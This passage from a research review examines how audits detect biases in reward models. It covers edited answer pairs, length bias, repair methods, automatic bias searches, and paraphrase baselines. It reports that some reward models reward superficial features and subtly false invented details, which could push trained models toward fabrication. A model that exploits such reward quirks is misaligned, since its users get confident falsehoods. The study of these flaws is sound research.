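| Agreement with the user | A sentence in the prompt suggesting an answer | Models sided with a wrong suggestion on 24% to 63% of questions they otherwise got right |
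| Model style | Nothing | Scores correlated weakly with how typical a text was of particular language models |

The answer-order test is the best controlled. In its free-form version, the question lists the options in a sentence, and the completion is the correct option, worded identically whether that option is listed first or last. On maths questions, the DeBERTa model was 37.2 points more accurate when the correct option came last. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B was 24.3 points more accurate when it came first, but order made no difference to that model's accuracy on another benchmark, BigBench. No change in tone or content can explain these differences. The multiple-choice version is slightly less well controlled, because moving an option also changes its letter.

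Adding a fixed phrase leaves nothing to the rewriter's discretion, but it can still change more than one property of an answer. For example, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" makes an answer seven words longer as well as less certain. The auditor knows exactly which words the edit added, and could test the effect of length by adding an equally long opening that expresses no doubt. Using a single phrase also tests only one way of hedging.

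Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favor an answer because the user suggested it. They kept only questions that the reward model answered correctly without a suggestion, so any disturbance to the prompt could only lower its accuracy. They also tried suggesting the correct answer, which helps separate this effect from deference to the user. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B still chose correctly on 95.9% of questions when the suggestion was correct, but it followed wrong suggestions on 23.7%, so the extra sentence alone explains only a few points of its error. The DeBERTa model chose correctly only 60.2% of the time even when the user was right, so much of its 63.3% rate of siding with wrong suggestions may be confusion rather than deference.

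The evidence on style is the weakest because it comes from correlations in existing texts, and texts typical of a particular language model may differ from others in quality as well as style. The correlations averaged about 0.1, and some reached 0.2 to 0.4.

### Why the findings on length differ

Length is the one attribute that all these studies examine, and at first sight they contradict one another.

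| Study | How the longer text came about | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | GPT-4 wrote more detailed answers | All ten reward models scored them above ordinary answers |
| Reber and colleagues | GPT-4o lengthened texts and shortened them again, with mostly empty phrases in the printed example | Much smaller effects than comparisons of averages suggested |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | GPT-4o did the same to its own answers, and the printed sample adds facts | The longer version won 60.1% of pairs, against 33.7% among people |
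| Fein and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B added explanation and context to correct maths solutions | Newer reward models more often ranked the long solution below a wrong answer |

The most puzzling contrast is between the second and third rows. Both studies rewrote texts twice with GPT-4o and used almost the same instruction, yet Reber and colleagues concluded that length bias may be "mainly an artifact" of naive evaluation. The two results are compatible because one is a skew and the other is an average effect. Skew is how often the longer text wins, regardless of the margin, so a skew of 60% can occur with an average effect close to zero. This happens in the eight forum answers that Reber and colleagues print, where the longer text wins five times.

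The two studies also define an unbiased model differently. Reber and colleagues test whether length changes the score, while Bharadwaj and colleagues test whether the reward model chooses as people do. A reward model that ignored length would pick the longer text about half the time, so it would still differ from people who pick it a third of the time. The studies also used different reward models, so part of the contrast may reflect real differences between those models.

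In the maths results, longer solutions did worse with a newer reward model from the Allen Institute for AI. It ranked the correct solution above a wrong one 81.2% of the time when the correct solution was concise, but only 56.2% when it was long. For the older DeBERTa model, the rate rose from 49.5% to 83.7%. Fein and colleagues suggest that developers overcorrected when they trained newer models not to favor verbose answers. This is plausible, but a small model wrote the long versions, expanding solutions of about 171 words to 477. If it introduced mistakes or repeated itself, some of the lower scores were deserved.

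The same four newer models show a positive correlation between score and length, from 0.27 to 0.47, on the ordinary answers in RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. So a correlation and an edit can suggest opposite biases in the same model. Studies of corrections often rely on the correlation. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), for example, reports a correlation of 0.468 on the benchmark RM-Bench, the lowest among the methods it compares. Length bias may explain part of a correlation this size, but better answers may also be longer.

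Pooling answers to different prompts causes another problem, because some prompts call for long answers and also tend to receive high scores. When Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published length correction, it reduced the average pooled correlation between length and score on one set of prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. However, among answers to the same prompt, the four newer reward models had negative correlations after the correction, and three of these were further from zero than before.

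Making a response longer can thus mean several different edits, and the studies tested different ones. Added information can't explain every preference for length, since *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that GPT-4 prefers long answers even when they are wrong. The evidence is too limited to show either that reward models have a general length bias or that the bias is an illusion.

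### What a reward model learns from edited pairs

Researchers also use edited pairs to repair reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues selected training pairs in which neither answer had the suspected attribute, then asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They trained the reward model on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per attribute to score the preferred answer above the edited one. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

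The training algorithm does not know which attribute the researchers had in mind. For a simple reward model that adds up weighted properties of a text, $r = \sum_k w_k \phi_k$, a training step on a preferred text $y^+$ and a rejected text $y^-$ changes each weight in proportion to

$$\big[1-\sigma(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))\big]\,\big[\phi_k(y^+)-\phi_k(y^-)\big]$$

The first factor is the same for every property, and the second is how much the two texts differ in property $k$. Training therefore lowers the weight of every property that is more common in the rejected text, whether or not the edit is named for it. If the rejected, vague version is also broader and has more headings, the reward model learns to penalize breadth and headings too.

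The pairs used for this repair isolate the intended feature less well than those used for the audit. GPT-4o rewrote both texts in each audit pair but edited only the losing text in each repair pair, so the reward model could partly learn to penalize GPT-4o's style. The losing text was also the worse answer before the edit. The audit can't show whether the reward model learned from these extra differences, because it uses the same kinds of edit and both of its texts come from GPT-4o.

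The results differ greatly between attributes.

| Attribute | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only vagueness and jargon clearly improved. The repair made the reward models favor structure less, even though people like it, and miscalibration on structure rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. A cleaner edit would not have prevented this, because the mistake was to treat structure as a fault.

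For length, retraining reduced skew by 15.2 points and miscalibration by 3.4. If every changed choice went from the longer text to the shorter one, about 61% of the changes brought the reward model into line with people. People preferred the shorter text in about 66% of pairs, so switching from longer to shorter at random would have done about as well. For jargon, the same calculation gives 83%, and people preferred the plainer text in 79% of pairs. Retraining seems to have made the reward models choose longer or jargon-heavy text less often, without making them better at detecting when people object to it. Noise in the human verdicts could account for part of this, especially for length.

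The average score on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, hardly changed, which Bharadwaj and colleagues take as a sign that the repair did no general harm. This is limited evidence, because Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a successful repair from one that moves the bias to another attribute. Telling them apart requires using the repaired model for training or to select answers, then measuring several attributes of the result. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published studies of repairs and found that none reports enough to confirm success.

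Some repairs try to separate the changes within the training data. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) notes that changing an answer's length usually changes its content too. It creates one set of edits that changes the length but keeps the meaning, and another that makes the content worse but keeps the length. It checks length by counting word pieces and uses a classifier to check that the meaning has been kept. This is more careful than a single instruction to lengthen an answer. But the method assumes that any preference between two answers of about the same length is due to content. Tone or formatting could also cause that preference, and the length edits include paraphrasing and format changes.

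*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method for training reward models. A language model lists qualities that should matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and then improves or worsens an answer in one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. The researchers acknowledge that these edits may also change other properties, such as length, and Crome is meant to offset those side changes.

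To counter this, they attach pairs of answers, including the edited ones, to an unrelated question and label the two answers as tied. For a score difference $\Delta$, the loss on a tied pair is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

The training loss is smallest, at about 0.69, when the two versions' scores are equal, and it rises to 1.13 when they differ by two points. Suppose an edit makes an answer both clearer and longer. The longer version should score higher on the original question. Neither version helps with an unrelated question, so any advantage that remains there must come from properties such as length, and training reduces that advantage.

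This works if the reward model gives length the same bonus whatever the question. But a reward model could also learn to reward length only in relevant answers. It would then score the two texts equally under the unrelated question and still score the longer one higher under the original. The paper's theoretical guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that changing a real quality never changes a superficial one.

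Crome's results are nonetheless encouraging. With Gemma-2-9B as the base model, reward models that compare two answers directly reached 87.8% accuracy on RewardBench when trained with Crome, compared with 81.2% after ordinary training and 82.5% with an earlier method of making reward models robust. For models that score each answer separately, Crome led the earlier method by only two points and did worse on the harder chat questions (65.8% against 69.2%).

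Srivastava and colleagues also tested Crome on 23 kinds of altered input, such as paraphrases and added irrelevant code, and it beat the earlier method on 21. The training data did not target these alterations, so this is better evidence of a general improvement than a test that repeats the training edits. Every version trained with ties also did better than a version trained on the edited pairs without ties, as one would expect if edited pairs alone teach a reward model some of the rewriter's side changes.

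## Audits that search for biases automatically

The audits described so far tested biases that researchers already suspected, so they couldn't find a bias that nobody had thought of. To find such biases, Wang and colleagues had language models propose possible biases, test them on edited pairs and refine the promising ones. They audited Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (Skywork-V2-8B), which led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. Among other oddities, they found that the model often scores an answer higher when the words have three spaces between them.

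An automatic search also makes collateral changes more dangerous. This search tests 320 candidate attributes per topic and selects for those whose edits raise the reward model's score most. An edit can raise the score because of the attribute itself or because of something else the rewriter tends to add with it.

### How the search works

The search runs separately for each of 20 topics, such as debugging Python code or asking the assistant to confirm a conspiracy theory.

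1. A language model sees several completions to the same prompt, sorted by score, and lists features that set the high-scoring ones apart. Wang and colleagues reversed the scores, so the model was looking for features of seemingly bad answers. They hoped this would steer it toward undesirable attributes. They also didn't mention reward model biases, in case it simply repeated well-known ones.
2. Another step groups similar suggestions and keeps 64 candidates.
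3. A rewriter, GPT-5-mini, adds each candidate attribute to a batch of completions. The reward model scores the originals and the rewrites, and an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picks the better text in each pair.
4. The search keeps the candidates that best combine a high reward effect with a low win rate from the judge.
5. A language model writes four variations of each survivor, and the cycle repeats. After five rounds, ten candidates remain.

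Let $R(A)$ be the average score difference between the versions with and without attribute $A$, and $J(A)$ the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with it, counting a tie as half. Wang and colleagues call $A$ a bias if

$$R(A) > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad J(A) < 0.5$$

The search uses the judge's preferences in place of people's, so it can't find a bias that the judge shares. The judges in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study chose sycophantic answers far more often than people did, so a search that used judges like these would discard a sycophancy bias.

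The definition also excludes attributes that the judge neither favors nor disfavors. Ending a coding answer with "Hope this helps!" raised Skywork-V2-8B's score by about 0.9 points with all three rewriters used in the final test. This is one of the cleanest results in the study, since the added text was a fixed phrase and the effect was similar across rewriters. Few people would think the phrase deserves almost a point, but the effect doesn't count as a bias because the judge's win rate was exactly 0.50.

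To see whether the first step misses obvious biases, Wang and colleagues gave a reward model artificial preferences for three attributes, such as bulleted lists. The proposing model found them most reliably when the sampled completions included a fair share both with and without the attribute. Each success rate came from only ten trials. The experiment tested the proposals and not the edits, so it doesn't show how often the search identifies the wrong attribute as the source of a bias.

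### Three rewriters and the final test

GPT-5-mini made all the edits during the search. Wang and colleagues then retested the surviving candidates on new prompts with two more rewriters, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, and removed duplicates and harmless attributes by hand. This left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. They tested these candidates once more on prompts not used in the search.

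For this last test they required evidence from at least two of the three rewriters, since one might have made a mistake. Each rewriter's edits give a p-value, the probability of so large an effect if there were really none. With the p-values in order, $p_1 < p_2 < p_3$, the partial conjunction test uses the middle one:

$$p_{\text{pc}} = 2p_2$$

Wang and colleagues multiplied the result by 17, the number of candidates, and required the product to be below 0.01, so the second-best rewriter needed a p-value below about 0.0003. They applied the test once to the reward model and once to the judge, and 10 of the 17 candidates passed both. The table shows six of the 17, with the judge's win rates in the same order as the rewriters.

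| Attribute | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Grok 4.1 Fast | Judge's win rates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends with "Hope this helps!" | +0.96 | +0.93 | +0.88 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | Failed with the judge |
| Triple spaces between words | +1.27 | +1.20 | +1.00 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | Passed |
| Uncited quotation from a named official | +1.29 | +1.24 | +1.10 | 0.18, 0.14, 0.08 | Passed |
| Encourages gathering evidence for a conspiracy theory | +1.73 | +2.08 | −0.17 | 0.32, 0.55, 0.11 | Passed |
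| Describes mistakes that get wrongdoers caught | +1.87 | +1.57 | +0.12 | 0.23, 0.57, 0.21 | Passed |
| Long bullet points in TikTok ideas | +6.37 | +0.27 | +0.99 | 0.33, 0.18, 0.27 | Failed with the reward model |

An auditor who used only GPT-5-mini as the rewriter would have reported long bullet points as the largest bias in the study, at more than six points. The other two rewriters produced effects of less than one point, so the large effect probably comes from something particular to GPT-5-mini's edits.

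But the evidence for two of the ten confirmed biases is weaker than it looks. For "gathering evidence", the reward model favored the edits by GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku, while the judge disfavored those by GPT-5-mini and Grok. Each test had the required two rewriters, but only GPT-5-mini's edits met both halves of the definition. For "mistakes that get wrongdoers caught", Grok's edits nominally met both halves too, but their effect on the reward model (+0.12) was too small to distinguish from zero. Requiring significant results on both tests from the same two rewriters would have excluded both attributes.

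GPT-5-mini's edits also had the largest effect for 12 of the 17 candidates, compared with about six expected if the rewriters were interchangeable. Their average effect was 2.0 points, compared with 1.3 for Claude Haiku and 0.8 for Grok. GPT-5-mini may simply write stronger versions of every attribute. The search could also have favored attributes for which GPT-5-mini makes helpful side changes, since it scored candidates using only that rewriter's edits. Unlike new prompts, new rewriters can correct for this kind of selection, so the figures from Claude Haiku and Grok are probably the better estimates.

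Agreement among all three rewriters doesn't establish the cause either, because they may all make the same unintended changes. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise 86 student essays written before ChatGPT existed. All three models shifted the essays' meaning in a common direction, even when told to make minimal edits, whereas human revisions shifted it in varied directions. For example, when Claude Haiku edited the grammar of one student's claim that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars", it dropped the "perhaps". However, the models were given feedback on how to improve the essays, so they were prompted to change more than Wang and colleagues' rewriters were.

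### Comparing the original with a single rewrite

Wang and colleagues' audit compares each original with a single rewrite, so any tidying by the rewriter counts toward the attribute's measured effect. Reber and colleagues rewrite twice to avoid this error, whose average size we call $c$. Some of the open models that wrote the originals had only one to three billion parameters, so a stronger rewriter would have had plenty to improve. Any such improvement would raise $R(A)$, and the search selects for attributes with high $R(A)$.

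The main defense against unintended changes is the rewriter's prompt, which forbids corrections unless the attribute requires them. For some experiments, the researchers also listed other properties to preserve. In the formatting tests, the rewriter had to keep the factual content and all other formatting. In the study of invented details, it could not change whether the answer refused the request.

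Some evidence suggests that $c$ was not large. When Wang and colleagues tested seven formatting attributes on 512 varied prompts, Skywork-V2-8B favored only bold text. A large bonus for being rewritten should have raised the scores for the other six as well. Adding triple spaces to workplace emails also lowered the score by 3.68 points. A small general bonus could still explain part of the weaker effects.

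The judge provides a second defense, since it would presumably prefer a tidier text too, so tidying alone should not satisfy $J(A) < 0.5$. This defense fails when the reward model and the judge respond to different parts of the same edit. For example, the named attribute might lower the judge's rating without affecting the reward model, while the extra words raise the reward model's score without affecting the judge. The attribute then passes both tests, although the reward model favors only the length. As with disagreements between reward models and people, the reward model and the judge do disagree about these two texts, whatever the rewriter changed, but the disagreement may be labeled with the wrong attribute.

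The attribute about wrongdoers' mistakes may be a case of this. All three printed pairs start from a refusal. In one, a user asks how to get into a sold-out concert without a ticket, and the original five-word response is "I can't fulfill that request." The rewriter added 24 words on what gets people caught, such as nervous behavior and mismatched identification. The judge could object to the addition because it helps the user do something wrong, while the reward model could score the rewrite higher simply because it contains more than a refusal. Adding 24 words about where to buy resale tickets instead would help show whether the mistakes themselves affect the score.

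### What the checks on the edits can miss

Wang and colleagues checked their edited pairs in four ways. First, GPT-5-mini judged whether each text had the target attribute. At least 91.8% of the rewrites had it for 16 of the 17 attributes, and 77.3% did for the remaining one, long bullet points. This confirms that the edits followed the instruction, but it doesn't rule out other changes.

One of the ten confirmed biases concerned affirming, in answers about conspiracy theories, that vigilance shows responsible skepticism. A third of the original answers already did this. If the rewriter left those answers unchanged, the average would understate the attribute's effect by about a third. If it added a second affirmation to them, the average would mix the effect of a first affirmation with that of a second.

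The second check compared the score changes from different rewriters. Across 4,320 edits per rewriter, the correlations were between 0.51 and 0.53. Part of this agreement is automatic, because the score changes being compared subtract the score of the same original. If all the scores were unrelated but equally variable, this alone would give a correlation of 0.5. Edits that keep most of the original are far from that extreme, but the correlation still doesn't show how much of the agreement comes from the target attribute, because side changes that all the rewriters make would also raise it.

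In the third check, GPT-5-mini rated 493 edits by each rewriter on a scale from 1 to 10. Between 95% and 99% received a 9 or 10. The rubric reserves a 10 for edits in which every change was necessary and no other aspect of the answer changed, and it gives length as an example of such an aspect. Nearly all of the 17 attributes require added words, so edits for them cannot meet that standard. Yet between 78% and 86% of the edits received a 10. GPT-5-mini seems to have either missed the change in length or treated it as part of the attribute. A high rating therefore suggests that the rewriter was careful, but it is weak evidence that nothing else changed along with the attribute.

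In the last check, one language model read an original and its rewrite and guessed which attribute the edit targeted, and a second model checked the guess against the actual target. About 93% of 255 guesses were essentially right, which shows that the target attribute was usually the most noticeable difference. Someone who read the chemtrails refusal before and after the edit would also name the advice to seek professional help, and would probably not mention that the answer had more than tripled in length.

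Experiments with planted changes suggest that an LLM judge can overlook or play down changes within a broader rewrite. In *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026), the model DeepSeek rejected an edit that only changed "often" to "always", because this altered the claim. When a broader rewrite contained the same change, DeepSeek called it minor and approved the text. Given a checklist, it rejected the broader rewrite and found a second change as well. When a rewriter adds an attribute to an answer, the addition could similarly distract a judge from a small change elsewhere.

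Some kinds of change are also harder for judges to notice than others. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven LLM judges on claims that an edit had made either broader or stronger. The judges responded more to broader claims than to stronger ones, scoring 0.383 and 0.262 on a measure of responsiveness. The difference varied with the type of edit, and another way of grouping the edits explained the results about equally well. If the pattern is general, a judge could easily miss that a rewriter has strengthened a claim by dropping a word like "perhaps".

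A stricter filter helps but still lets some bad edits through. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) had a language model add or remove negations in product reviews without changing the opinion, for example by replacing "doesn't work" with "fails". Two LLM judges compared the texts without knowing which one was edited or what was supposed to change. They accepted only 58% of the pairs, but two LLM readers still classed between 12% and 22% of the accepted edits as broken or as changing the opinion, its intensity or a fact.

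LLM ratings can find failed edits and identify the more careful of two rewriters, but they can't show that an edited pair differs in only one respect. Klein tested the LLM judges by planting errors, which gives an auditor some idea of how many real errors they miss. Programs can measure length and formatting directly, so those don't need a judge.

### Triple spaces

The triple-space bias came from an accident. One of the sampled answers to questions about politics contained a typo, so the first round proposed "minor spelling or typographical errors". The search then moved through related attributes:

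| Round | Attribute | Reward effect | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Extra spacing | +0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Three spaces after each word | +0.41 | 0.03 |

An auditor can completely rule out careless edits when testing triple spacing, because a program can insert the spaces, and deleting the extra ones must return the original text exactly. The three rewriters also gave very similar results in the final test, so it's hard to doubt that Skywork-V2-8B scores triple-spaced answers about politics higher.

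It is less clear what the reward model responds to. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words that often include the space in front. Tripling the spaces probably puts an extra token between each pair of words, which makes the answer much longer for the reward model but not for a reader. The answer also becomes unlike most of the text the model was trained on. Adding the spaces always changes the tokens, so even a perfect rewriter can't avoid this collateral change. An auditor could test the length explanation by adding the same number of other meaningless tokens, such as line breaks or dots.

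"Extra spacing" is also ambiguous, because it could mean two spaces, three, or an irregular mixture. This might explain the difference between 0.91 and 0.41, but it could also be chance, since each figure came from a different batch of 32 prompts. If each prompt supplied one pair, the final test's results imply a margin of error of roughly 0.85 points on each figure. GPT-5-mini's triple spaces scored 1.27 in that larger test, more than either version had scored in the search.

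The effect of adding triple spaces varies widely by topic. Wang and colleagues added them to 240 completions for each of 20 topics. The effect ranged from +2.37 for conspiracy theories to −3.68 for workplace emails. It was clearly positive for 11 topics and clearly negative for 7, including Python code and explanations of science. The simple average across topics is 0.07, so an audit that pooled them would have found almost no effect.

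Skywork-V2-8B therefore favors triple spaces only in particular kinds of conversation. A developer who trained it to penalize them everywhere would be correcting a bias that it doesn't have in emails or code.

### Invented details

The second case study began with questions about plausible events that never happened, such as a secret update that let PlayStation 5 and PC players play together. The search found that Skywork-V2-8B favored answers with an uncited quotation from a named official. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader bias and wrote their own attribute, the inclusion of specific, invented details that are subtly false. Adding such details raised the score by 2.52 ± 0.51 points, enough to win about 93% of comparisons under the Bradley-Terry formula. The judge preferred the version with invented details in only 15.6% of pairs.

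On these questions, the reward model gives higher scores to answers that mislead the user, so training a language model on these scores would encourage it to make things up. Wang and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why language models become more convincing during training without becoming more accurate.

But the edit doesn't show that the reward model favors falsehood. Before the edit, a typical answer in the printed pairs for this topic says that the assistant can't verify the event. Adding an invented detail makes the answer false, but it also makes the answer more specific and more confident, and makes it seem to address the question. The rewriter had to preserve the length, the style and whether the answer refused, but not these properties. A reward model that favored specific answers and had no way to check them would give the same result.

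To separate the two, an auditor needs details that are specific and true. None exist for an event that never happened, so the test has to use real events:

| | Vague | Specific |
|---|---|---|
| True | Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in the late 1960s | Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969 |
| False | Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in the early 1960s | Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on 14 July 1969 |

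The difference in reward between the two specific sentences measures the effect of falsity, since they have the same length, form and apparent confidence. The difference between the two true sentences measures the effect of specificity. Suitable material already exists in PlausibleQA, MMLU and other question sets with known right and wrong answers, on which *One Bias After Another* evaluates the same reward model. But real events are easier to check than invented ones, so the auditor should include obscure facts that the reward model probably doesn't know.

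Whether the reward model can tell true details from false ones would affect the repair. If it can't, a penalty on specific claims would also discourage correct, precise answers. The developer would do better to train it on pairs like the two specific sentences, or to give it a way to check facts.

### Training a model to name the attributes

Wang and colleagues' search has to start again for each topic. By contrast, He and colleagues trained a language model, RewardExplainer, to look at two scored completions and name the behaviors that account for the difference in score. They first trained it to imitate explanations written by GPT-4o. They then had it suggest several explanations for each of 4,000 pairs and applied their two-way test, which adds the behavior to one completion and removes it from the other. Finally, they trained it to prefer explanations whose edits had moved both scores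 in the predicted direction.

With FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 as the reward model, 48.4% of the explanations from the best version of RewardExplainer passed the two-way test on new pairs, compared with 35.6% of GPT-4o's. An edit that was equally likely to raise or lower each score would pass a quarter of the time by chance, so a single pass is weak evidence.

The gain from training may also overstate how much better the explainer became at identifying what the reward model favors. He and colleagues rewarded explanations whose edits changed the score, then measured success the same way with a different rewriter. An explainer could therefore also improve on this test by choosing behaviors that a rewriter can't add without adding something else. The two-way test removes some of this advantage, but a side change that reverses along with the behavior still passes in both directions.

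Some of the printed edits change more than the behavior being tested. One behavior was "directly answers the question before providing additional context", and the question was why cattle can fly. The lower-scoring answer was muddled and implied that cattle have wings. The rewriter put "No—cattle cannot fly" in front of it, which raised the score by 2.73 points. This edit put a direct answer first, but it also added a correct answer that the text had lacked. In the higher-scoring text, the rewriter only moved the correct answer to a later sentence, and the score fell by 1.31 points. This drop is closer to the effect of answering first.

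In another example, the behavior was to ask what kind of wave the user meant. When adding this question, the rewriter also deleted an irrelevant one about waves on the moon, and the score rose by 2.47 points. Removing a similar request from a good answer lowered the score by only 0.31 points. Both explanations count as full successes because the test records only the direction of each change.

For the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues looked for explanations that passed the two-way test on pairs where the reward model had disagreed with people. They grouped these into six suspected biases:

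- padding
- polished or prestigious wording
- repeating the user's own context
- covering more than the question asked
- decisive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

The human disagreement concerned the original pairs, which differed in many ways, so it doesn't show that people objected to the named behavior. The six biases are also not clearly distinct. He et al. illustrate them with rewrites of one sentence, "You can expect around 70% accuracy." Five of the six rewrites are longer than the original, so a preference for length alone could produce five of these biases. The exception is the rewrite for decisive wording, which changes "can" to "should".

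He and colleagues also used the suspected biases to build training data for repairing the reward models. RM-Mistral-7B's average on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to superficially attractive answers, rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so targeting the biases accounts for less than a third of the gain. The advantage over ordinary data was larger on a second benchmark, JudgeBiasBench. For a newer Skywork model, it was very small on both benchmarks. The named behaviors seem to be useful targets for training, and they can be useful even if their names don't identify the exact causes.

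### Why removing an attribute is harder than adding one

In He and colleagues' test, both LLM judges rated removals below additions when the rewriter had only a plain instruction (7.97 against 9.38 from one judge). A plausible reason is that a rewriter can often add a behavior in one sentence, while removing a style or a level of detail may mean changing the whole answer. He and colleagues account for this in their removal prompt, which ranks successful removal above minimal change.

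The ratings have the weaknesses described earlier, and a low rating could also mean that the edit left some of the behavior in place rather than changing other things. Still, the gap matters for double rewriting, which always includes one addition and one removal and assumes that their unintended changes have the same average effect.

Suppose each addition brings side changes worth $a$ points and each removal brings side changes worth $d$ points, and that later edits leave these changes in place. The errors in the estimated effect are then:

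| Original completion | Error with a single rewrite | Error with a double rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Lacks the attribute | $+a$ | $-d$ |
| Has the attribute | $-d$ | $+a$ |

For side changes of this kind, the second rewrite replaces the error from adding the attribute with the error from removing it, or the reverse. Suppose additions are clean ($a = 0$) and the side changes from each removal lower the score by 0.2 points. Double rewriting is then correct for completions that started with the attribute. For completions that lacked it, double rewriting overstates the effect by 0.2, although a single rewrite would have been correct. Typo corrections still cancel, because the second rewrite has no typos left to fix.

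Wang and colleagues' audit mostly adds attributes to completions that lack them, so its single rewrites mostly avoid removals, which are messier, but the rewriter can still tidy the text. An auditor could reduce both problems by using a third rewrite to add the attribute again and comparing the last two texts. Both texts would be tidy and contain the side changes from the removal, leaving an error of only $a$. Content that the rewriter adds and removes along with the attribute would still distort the result.

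## Comparing targeted edits with neutral paraphrases

When a rewriter adds an attribute to a completion, part of the score change may come from the rewriting itself. Double rewriting is meant to cancel that part with a second edit. An auditor can also measure it by having the same rewriter reword the completion without changing the attribute. If the reworded version gains as many points as the edited one, the audit provides no evidence that the reward model gives higher scores for the attribute.

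In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues develop this kind of comparison. They tested question-answering language models, so only part of their method applies to reward models.

### A control for small edits

Researchers often look for bias in a language model by changing one detail of a prompt, such as a patient's gender, and checking whether the answer changes. Yang and colleagues argue that even this edit is a compound treatment, because the model may be reacting to the changed words rather than to the gender. They use a form of the average effect, one of VanderWeele and Hernán's three remedies for treatments with several versions. They accept whatever wordings the edit produces and test whether the edit changes the answers more than harmless rewording does.

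A neutral paraphrase has to change about as much text as the targeted edit it is compared with. In one set of medical prompts, Llama-3.1-8B was asked whether the patient could manage at home. Its answer changed 6% of the time when paraphrases changed 5% of the tokens, and 14% of the time when they changed 60%. Comparing a light edit with a heavy paraphrase would therefore make the edit look harmless.

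1. The researchers count the token changes that turn the original prompt into the edited one and divide by the length of the original.
2. GPT-5.2 paraphrases the original and tries to change the same share of tokens. It gets feedback on the measured share and has up to 50 attempts.
3. The researchers accept a paraphrase within half a percentage point of the target. If there is none, they take the closest one that does not exceed it.

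In one 58-token question about arm pain after sneezing, the gender swap changed one token, and so did the paraphrase, which replaced "somewhat" with "fairly" in describing how intense the ache was. Paraphrases matched the size of the edit for 98% of the gender edits in this dataset, but for only 22% of the edits that changed more than a fifth of the tokens. The other paraphrases in that group changed a smaller share of the tokens than the edits did, by an average of 27 percentage points.

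### Measuring the change

The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of prompts for which the answer changes. It misses changes in confidence. A model that goes from 95% to 85% sure of "yes" still answers "yes". Yang and colleagues therefore also compare the probabilities that the model gives to each answer. If $P$ holds these probabilities for the original prompt, $Q$ holds them for the altered one and $M$ is the average of the two, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

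$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k P(k)\log_2\frac{P(k)}{M(k)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k Q(k)\log_2\frac{Q(k)}{M(k)}$$

It is 0 when the probabilities are the same and 1 when they do not overlap. Three further metrics are the related Kullback-Leibler divergence and two measures of how well the answers before and after the edit agree across the whole dataset.

For each of the two divergences, the researchers compute one value per prompt for the edit and one for the paraphrase, then use a paired t-test to check whether the edit's values are larger on average. For the other metrics, they resample the prompts many times and count how often the difference disappears. In simulations, tests on the divergences detected moderate effects far more often than tests on the flip rate did. The tests gave false alarms about 4% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

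All five metrics measure the size of a change but not its direction. When Yang and colleagues have reason to expect a particular direction, they use a regression to estimate how far the edit moves the model toward one answer.

### What remained after the comparison

| Dataset | Edit | Result compared with paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA, 8B DeepSeek model | Swap the patient's gender | 14.9% of answers changed, against 14.1% (p = 0.27) |
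| MedQA, 70B DeepSeek model | The same | 7.4% changed, against 6.0% (p = 0.04) |
| MedPerturb | Change or remove gender, add uncertain or colorful language | 5 of 120 tests significant |
| Q-Pain | Change the patient's race and gender | 4 of 5 significant effects had a significant paraphrase effect beside them |
| DiscrimEval | Change the age, race or gender of the person in a decision | 0 of 14 changes significant |
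| Bias-in-Bios | Swap the gender in a biography | Clear shift from "professor" toward "nurse" for women |

The researchers kept 919 medical exam questions from MedQA for which gender should not matter to the diagnosis. Without the baseline, a 14.9% flip rate would look like strong evidence of gender bias.

The MedPerturb tests covered 100 patient descriptions, three yes-or-no questions and two Llama models. All five significant results came from adding expressive language, such as exclamations and "really", and occurred only with the smaller model. On the question about managing at home, the share of answers that changed was 17 percentage points higher with this edit than with paraphrasing. The models' answers also vary when the same prompt is repeated. Changes in the answers exceeded this random variation in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but in 12 of those 14 they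 did not exceed the paraphrase baseline.

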